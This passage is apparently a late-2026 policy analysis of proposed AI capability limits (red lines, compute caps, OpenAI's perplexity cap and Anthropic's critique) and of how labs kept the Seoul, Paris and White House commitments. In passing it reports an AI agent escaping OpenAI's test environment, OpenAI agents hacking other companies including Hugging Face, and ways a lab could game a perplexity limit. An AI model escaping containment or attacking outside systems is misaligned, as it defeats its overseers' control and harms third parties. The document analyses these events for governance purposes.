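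Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and guesses vary widely. The experiments suggest that developers facing this uncertainty will endorse an ambitious target and then each do slightly less than it requires. An agreed limit could help by giving them a known threshold. If every lab will stop restraining its pace as soon as one lab crosses the limit, crossing it causes a loss wherever the real danger lies. This works only if the other labs can see the crossing, and the players in these experiments saw one another's decisions too late to respond.

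### The red-lines call and its deadline

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought an international agreement by the end of 2026, with lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

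The list has since passed 300 names and includes people from both main AI powers. Among them are OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer and several senior Chinese scientists. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, according to Transformer.

They could agree more easily because they did not have to choose any lines. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, offer examples without endorsing any of them, and some would pass Schelling's test much better than others. A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI rests on a difference of kind, and the United States and China have already accepted it. A ban on mass manipulation by systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" rests on a difference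 of degree, and people would argue about which experts to use for the comparison.

A third example would prohibit systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. A lab could meet this seemingly clear rule by having a manager approve a week of automated research every Monday, even if no one understood what its systems were doing.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February and that the UN dialogue in Geneva would define them in July. Neither happened. The leaders who called for control of frontier models in September did not specify values for their capability thresholds.

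Even the organisers' plan for December was more modest than the deadline called for. They suggested a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, and either would leave the operational lines for later. Transformer predicted in 2025 that American opposition would keep the call from achieving much, and so far that looks right.

### Limiting recursive self-improvement

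Other campaigners want to restrict a specific activity, recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 AI Safety Connect and other civil-society groups issued a statement on limiting it. The same month, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's position that countries should press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel noted that the UN's human rights chief had urged the same.

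Using AI to do AI research is the activity that many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* fear most, so it is a sensible thing to limit. However, the word "limit" leaves open how much is allowed. "No AI in AI research" would be as clear as "no gas" in war, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Labs have already gone some way down this path, and few would probably accept a rule that made them all stop.

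Outsiders also cannot see automated research the way soldiers can see gas, because it happens on a company's own computers, often with models the company has never released. Brakel therefore asked governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that lets others check what AI chips are doing, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States. That may well be necessary, but a limit that has to start immediately cannot depend on it.

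### Counting the computation in a training run

Governments have mostly set thresholds for AI models by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule capped the computation used in training, but a cap could use the same measure.

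A common rule of thumb makes the measure easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is just under 10²⁶. Another 4 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit, though the two models would be hard to tell apart. Still, the developer knows before it starts whether a run will exceed the limit, and a run this large needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide completely. Outsiders can see a data centre from the air, but not what is running inside.

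A fixed cap on training computation becomes looser as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth of that in two years. A cap of 10²⁶ would then permit models that would take nine times as many operations to train today. That cap would already miss some frontier models. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI, Anthropic responds") reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

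A cap could instead cover the computing power a company devotes to AI research as a whole. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps to limits on individual models. He argues that under model limits, companies would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited. However, a breach of a compute cap would be harder to define, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon.

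### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki, who had signed the call for red lines, suggested a way to measure one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

#### A small example

Suppose two models read the same text and predict each word before they see it. These are the probabilities each gave to the word that came next.

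| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| dog | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| barked | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| loudly | 1/4 | 1/2 |

You get the perplexity by multiplying the probabilities, dividing 1 by the result, and taking the fourth root because there are four words. For Model A, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. For Model B, the product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 2. This means Model B's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

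Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. The loss is 1.04 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B, and lower is better.

#### Where the proposed limit might fall

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, and gives GPT-3.5 a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but wrote that he did not know what they would be.

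Progress towards that window has been quick. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

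Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They supported evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. She points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance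 or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a limit that lifts only when a working safeguard exists would still be a limit. But whether it restrains anyone depends on who decides that the safeguard works. If the lab that wants to move on decides, it is in much the same position as the child, who also thought each step was fine.

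OpenAI can point to some evidence of good faith. It said that after an agent escaped from its test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It also published scores that competitors can use to judge its progress.

#### The same number at two companies

A limit of 0.69 has some appeal as a focal point because it corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the coin-toss level in the example. But a model's loss per token depends on how its company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 10. If one company cuts the paragraph into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim notes, so its models would look much closer to the limit if losses per token were compared directly.

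OpenAI staff replied, correctly, that adjusting for this was easy. One way is to divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Everyone would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare without much trouble. Davidmanheim's complaint was more that people acting in good faith would not leave their rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. A little inequality was enough to break up coordination between students choosing X or Y, so a first draft that visibly favours its author is a poor start.

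### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own curve, and gave three reasons why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself.

First, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which is what perplexity measures. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as mathematics and coding and gets feedback on its success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that combines results from many tests.

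| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

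In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released over 18 months. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable reasoning models. Ivanov doubts that we can assume the leading labs' closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a perplexity cap could slow progress by about half at most.

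Kaplan's second reason is that a lab could deliberately worsen its score while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives a probability of zero to every word with a Z. More subtly, a developer could train a model that scores 0.68 to give a probability of one in a million to one ordinary token in every fifty. Each of those tokens would then add about 13.8 to the total, raising the average to about 0.94 and making a model in Pachocki's window look weaker than GPT-4.

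Larsen and colleagues expect auditors who can read the training methods and data to catch anything that blatant. They are less sure about changes a lab might have honest reasons to make, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

The third reason is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

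Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that a lab has made but not yet used. If the limit loosens or somebody steals the discoveries, progress could jump close to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because an incomplete standard can improve later and some of the time gained may be worth having even if progress speeds up afterwards.

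Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs. The three added measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are easier to dispute, since capability tests go out of date and a lab can train a model to do badly on them. Lorica makes the fair point that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete.

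### How the candidates compare

| Limit | Can rivals see a breach? | Is there a natural stopping place? | Does it stay meaningful as methods improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Hardly, without inspection | Yes, a person decides | Yes, if the person has time to think |
| Less recursive self-improvement | Only from inside the lab | No, labs already rely on AI | Yes |
| 10²⁶ operations per training run | Partly, from chips and power | No, only a round number | No |
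| A perplexity cap | Only with auditors and a shared test | Weakly, at a perplexity of 2 | Partly, other training still adds ability |
| Kaplan's combined measures | Only with auditors in the lab | No | Mostly, with new tests |

The limit with the best stopping place in the table has the least to do with the pace of development. Every limit that would slow the labs is a matter of degree, and rivals would need someone inside a lab to confirm most breaches. The enemies Schelling described had to guess where their shared limits lay, but AI developers can talk to each other, so they can agree on a number that nobody would have guessed. That number is still easy to change, and each lab will have reasons to change it in its own favour.

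A drafter could avoid some of this by using a number to decide when a duty begins and a difference of kind for the duty itself. A clause might read, "No developer will use a model above the agreed score for AI research until outside inspectors have tested it." The inspectors would know whether they had tested the model. The score could be based on perplexity, computation or both, and an error in it would cause an unnecessary inspection or let one model through early, which is less serious than a mistake in a permanent ceiling. According to Brakel, Altman and Dario Amodei had both proposed on-site inspectors by late September, so their companies would be accepting something close to what the two men had already suggested.

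Passing the test would not make a model safe, and a lab could still misreport its score to avoid the inspectors. But the test would give the other labs a specific question to ask before the new model starts work on its successor, and they would learn something if the lab refused to answer.

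## Turning the text into commitments and checking whether they are kept

A commitment to outside inspection has little effect until someone is responsible for arranging the test by a set date. The governments at the summits rarely made commitments that specific. At Seoul, their ministers set a deadline for proposing thresholds of severe risk, but they missed it. Companies made a separate promise at the same summit that specified who would do what by when, so outsiders could check whether each company had kept it.

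### The company promise at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, so they had almost nine months. Each framework was supposed to set out:

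- the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, with specific examples
- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds
- what it would do if a model reached one

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. This comes close to a promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, and could set them at levels it never expected to reach. The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons. A company could therefore drop this promise, explain why, and claim to be still keeping the commitments.

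The main advantage of the Seoul promise was that anyone could see whether a framework existed. At Bletchley, six months earlier, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but the public had to rely on a journalist to learn whether they had done so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

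#### Who met the deadline

Four more companies joined the original sixteen. The British government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that March. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list, names the signatories that had not published a policy.

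| What they published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing listed | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

By METR's count of documents, ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework, if we include xAI's draft. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged what the documents contained. Nine days after the summit opened, it reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, although both of those companies had published something.

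The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline. Mistral AI, which was still on METR's list of companies without a framework, signed another set of commitments in November 2026.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, many by video. The signatories write that the Seoul company commitments and September's Call for Control laid the groundwork. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), sets out three commitments.

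| Commitment | Who has to act | What they are to do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers jointly | Develop shared standards and methods; publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | No date |
| Responsibility according to each actor's role | Mostly developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support outside evaluation; be able to shut models down | No date |
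| Information sharing and early warning | All three groups; governments for whistleblowers | Share timely information on serious incidents; offer confidential channels for raising concerns | No date |

The most specific promise is that developers will have "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model, including during training and internal use. Unlike the tests that the Call for Control asked for, this clearly covers a model that a lab keeps for its own research. However, it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it does not help with an agent that has already escaped onto another company's computers.

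Other promises depend on arrangements that may not exist. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with existing practices. A company that has never allowed an independent evaluation could argue that refusing one is consistent with its existing practices. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and their government has chosen to let the industry regulate itself, so this commitment may require very little of them.

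The wording on incidents is even weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but none has to report a particular incident to a particular body within a set number of hours.

#### Who signed and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine countries. It omits the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI, without explanation. The Call remains open, so the list may still change.

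Britain, France and Japan had not been among the first signatories of the Call for Control. The more important change is that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves signed this text, alongside governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that their own government did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and the lists include neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Of the sixteen original Seoul companies, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in Paris.

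The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the red-lines call, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc points out that it has no shared risk limits. This is a fair complaint, but a text without limits can still be useful if its signatories publish comparable test results, which they could do without waiting for Google or the Chinese government.

#### One word in two versions

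The French presidency's English text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists four areas that urgently need results: "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch copy lists the same four, but Canada's published version omits verification.

Canada seems to have published about an hour before France, judging by the times on the two pages, so it may have used an earlier draft. But Canada updated its page that evening, and the word "verification" was still missing. The difference does not change anyone's duties, because the word appears in the introduction and in none of the three commitments. In a later negotiation, though, a company that dislikes inspections could quote the Canadian text to show that it had never agreed on the need for verification. The two governments could fix the discrepancy in a few minutes.

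### What the compliance studies found

The longest record of compliance comes from the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. They covered safety testing, security and public trust. Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using information published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of them and settled the rest with their colleagues.

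The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80.0 and Google at 76.7. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3. The results for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise to the White House | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Report what it should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
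| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was among the weakest areas. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on all three indicators and none of the other five got full marks, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8 per cent.

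A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its word, because the companies had promised public reports on only some of these matters and there are good reasons to keep security details secret. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero, such as Salesforce, mostly do not develop models, so they had fewer weights to protect. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partnered with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

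#### Grades for the Seoul frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks published after Seoul against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. In the first version of the study, the companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Few companies specified how capable a model must become before they would pause development, though all had promised at Seoul to set thresholds and explain what they would do if a model reached one.

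The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts used public documents and companies' survey answers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Seoul column below comes from the list of signatories, not the index.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
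|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F | F | F |

These grades are the opinions of seven people, and an institute that campaigns against superintelligence chose the questions. A C in July 2026 may not mean the same as a C a year earlier, because the experts may expect more as models become more dangerous. But the index is useful for comparing companies in the same month. Among the lowest-graded companies, signing at Seoul made no visible difference. Z.ai and Mistral signed, but their frameworks got the same grades as those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, respectively, which did not.

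### When high compliance means little

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with treaties is not reassuring, because most treaties ask governments for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement was not very important, since governments keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs and his colleagues measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need more enforcement because governments can gain more by cheating on them.

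Judging promises by their compliance rates can favour the ones that change less. Suppose ten labs promise to publish a description of each new model, and nine already do. If all ten comply, compliance is 100 per cent, but only one lab has changed what it does. Suppose the same ten then promise to let outsiders inspect their models before internal use, which none of them does yet, and six comply. Compliance is only 60 per cent, but six labs have changed what they do.

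The White House scores fit this warning fairly well. Every company reported what its models could do, which it also needed to tell its customers. Wang and colleagues themselves say market forces encourage such reporting. Only two companies had arrangements to share information with the government, which benefited them much less.

Downs's opponents, especially the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, blamed most breaches on unclear wording and a lack of means to comply rather than on cheating. The White House study also supports them. Its scorers disagreed about nearly a quarter of the cases and named vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children" that can be read in many ways, as one of the main causes. Precise wording might therefore improve compliance with easy promises, but it cannot by itself make a lab give up something valuable.

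The study cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because all 16 companies had signed them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7. The six may have tried harder to keep their commitments, but they may also have been doing most of these things before they signed.

### Telling influence from coincidence

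To judge whether a text influenced a company, an outsider needs to consider whether the company cited the text, what it gave up, when it acted, and what it would have done anyway. The Seoul frameworks are a good test case because there were so many of them.

When Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks, both companies linked them to the Seoul commitments. A citation like this is helpful but proves little on its own. It is stronger evidence in a document that explains the decision to the company's own staff or investors.

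The timing is better evidence of influence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline or on it. It is very unlikely that four competitors finished such a document in the same ten days by coincidence. xAI's draft also looks rushed to meet the deadline. A text without a deadline, like the Paris Call, will never produce such a cluster, so any influence it has will be harder to detect.

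Allowing for what the companies would have done anyway, the Seoul promise still had an effect, but a smaller one. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI had one by the end of that year, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The promise can therefore explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks. The law may also explain later changes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that five leading companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have such frameworks, so an update in 2026 is much weaker evidence of Seoul's effect than a first draft in February 2025.

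Writing a framework takes only a few weeks of staff time, and the company decides what goes into it. To show that the Seoul promise had a deeper effect, someone would need to find a company that dropped or delayed a model it would otherwise have released, because the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds.

There is therefore good evidence that Seoul made several companies publish frameworks they would not have published that month, but only weak evidence that these frameworks changed which models the companies built. However, the frameworks gave legislators something to copy. Stelling and colleagues note that both the EU's code of practice for AI developers and California's law rely on such frameworks. A voluntary text can thus have its largest effect after a public body with the power to enforce it adopts it. The US National Institutes of Health did this when it based its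 1976 guidelines on the rules the biologists had drawn up at Asilomar.

### What the labs did in 2026

#### February: a promise withdrawn

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It then revised the policy four more times, so there have been more versions since February than in the two and a half years before.

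The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and accused the companies of "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

All four companies were among the most important signatories at Seoul, where they promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. It is debatable whether they broke that promise, because the text lets them change their approach if they explain why. But the episode is strong evidence that the text had little influence, since all four loosened their own versions of the promise when keeping it started to look burdensome.

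The two-lab game predicts this, since a company that keeps a promise to pause alone gets the game's worst outcome. A company gives up much less by promising to pause only if its main rivals have made the same promise, and Anthropic could have kept such a promise without falling behind. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but a conditional pledge would probably last longer than the old one.

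#### September: evaluators with badges

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei proposed that frontier labs give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops so they could watch safety practices from inside. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this at once. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

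Altman's reply is one of the clearest cases of one lab's statement influencing another's. He referred directly to Amodei's proposal and answered within days. OpenAI also needed to restore trust after its agents hacked into other companies that summer, which gave it a separate reason to welcome evaluators. Still, it might have chosen a different remedy if Amodei had not described this one.

The sequence resembles the one-way messages in Charness's experiment, after which most pairs cooperated. A promise of access doesn't guarantee it, but others could check whether the promise was kept if each company named its evaluators and published the date they started, the systems they could see and what they were free to report. What they are free to report matters most, because evaluators who need the company's permission to publish cannot warn its rivals about a breach.

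The Paris Call cannot have caused either offer, since it came almost two months later. It also requires less than the companies had offered. A company with evaluators in its offices would easily satisfy a promise to support outside evaluation "as appropriate", so full compliance with that part of the Call may not show that Anthropic and OpenAI did anything beyond what they had already offered.

#### September: the White House accord

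On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to introduce internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well the models follow human intentions. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the results.

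The accord covers Google, Meta and xAI, all of which stayed out of the Paris Call. It is also firmer on outside checks, since the companies promised to work with an auditor rather than to support evaluation "where appropriate". Within each company, a board committee is responsible for the commitments and will find it awkward to ignore a bad report. An outsider could fairly easily check whether each company has set up a committee and hired an auditor.

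Nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

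Meta's signature is informative because Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. The accord called for audits and committees, which large companies already use for their finances, but not for a slowdown, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his position. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this kind of broad agreement on a text that leaves out the most demanding commitment.

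Private lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than the accord does, because a court can order a company to pay damages whether or not it signed the accord. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

#### November: a delayed training run

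On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

This delay is the strongest candidate in 2026 for a sacrifice made for the common purpose. Anthropic gave up time, the hardest thing for developers to replace, while its rivals remained free to train. Amodei cited safety when he announced the delay. The title also links it to his September essay, and through that essay to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement he signed in July.

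The link to any text that other labs had accepted is much weaker. The July signers had promised nothing about their own work. Anthropic had signed the Paris Call three weeks before the announcement, so the timing fits, but the Call contains no request for delays. The main influence on Anthropic may have been Amodei's own stated position, which would have seemed insincere if the company had not slowed down.

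Outsiders also do not know exactly what Anthropic would have done otherwise, because only the company knows when it first planned to start the run and whether everything would have been ready. Evaluators with employee-like access could settle this by looking at the original schedule, so they could confirm restraint as well as catch breaches.

Even a genuine delay can have very little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled this six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because a lab can keep improving its methods while it waits, and other labs may reach the same capabilities first.

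The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it omits some of what Anthropic might gain from the delay. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft, and better alignment work could make the next model safer. The delay also gives rivals evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss to act with restraint, which is more useful to them than another signature. A simultaneous delay by all the leading labs would presumably postpone dangerous capabilities by much more, but neither the Paris Call nor the White House accord includes a request for one.

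## Worked example: the compact proposed for the 2027 G20

Britain will have the next chance to ask rival labs and their governments to act together when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. The group's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. He has so far offered principles but no draft, so his officials can still avoid the weaknesses of earlier texts.

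### Four guardrails and a timetable

Burnham presented the plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
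2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned the prime minister, published the transcript. In Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail his office left out of its list.

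In September Burnham had told the UN General Assembly that he wanted common principles and standards to provide transparency and access (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). By November his central demand was human control. Advice from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, helps to explain the change. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they called this highly uncertain.

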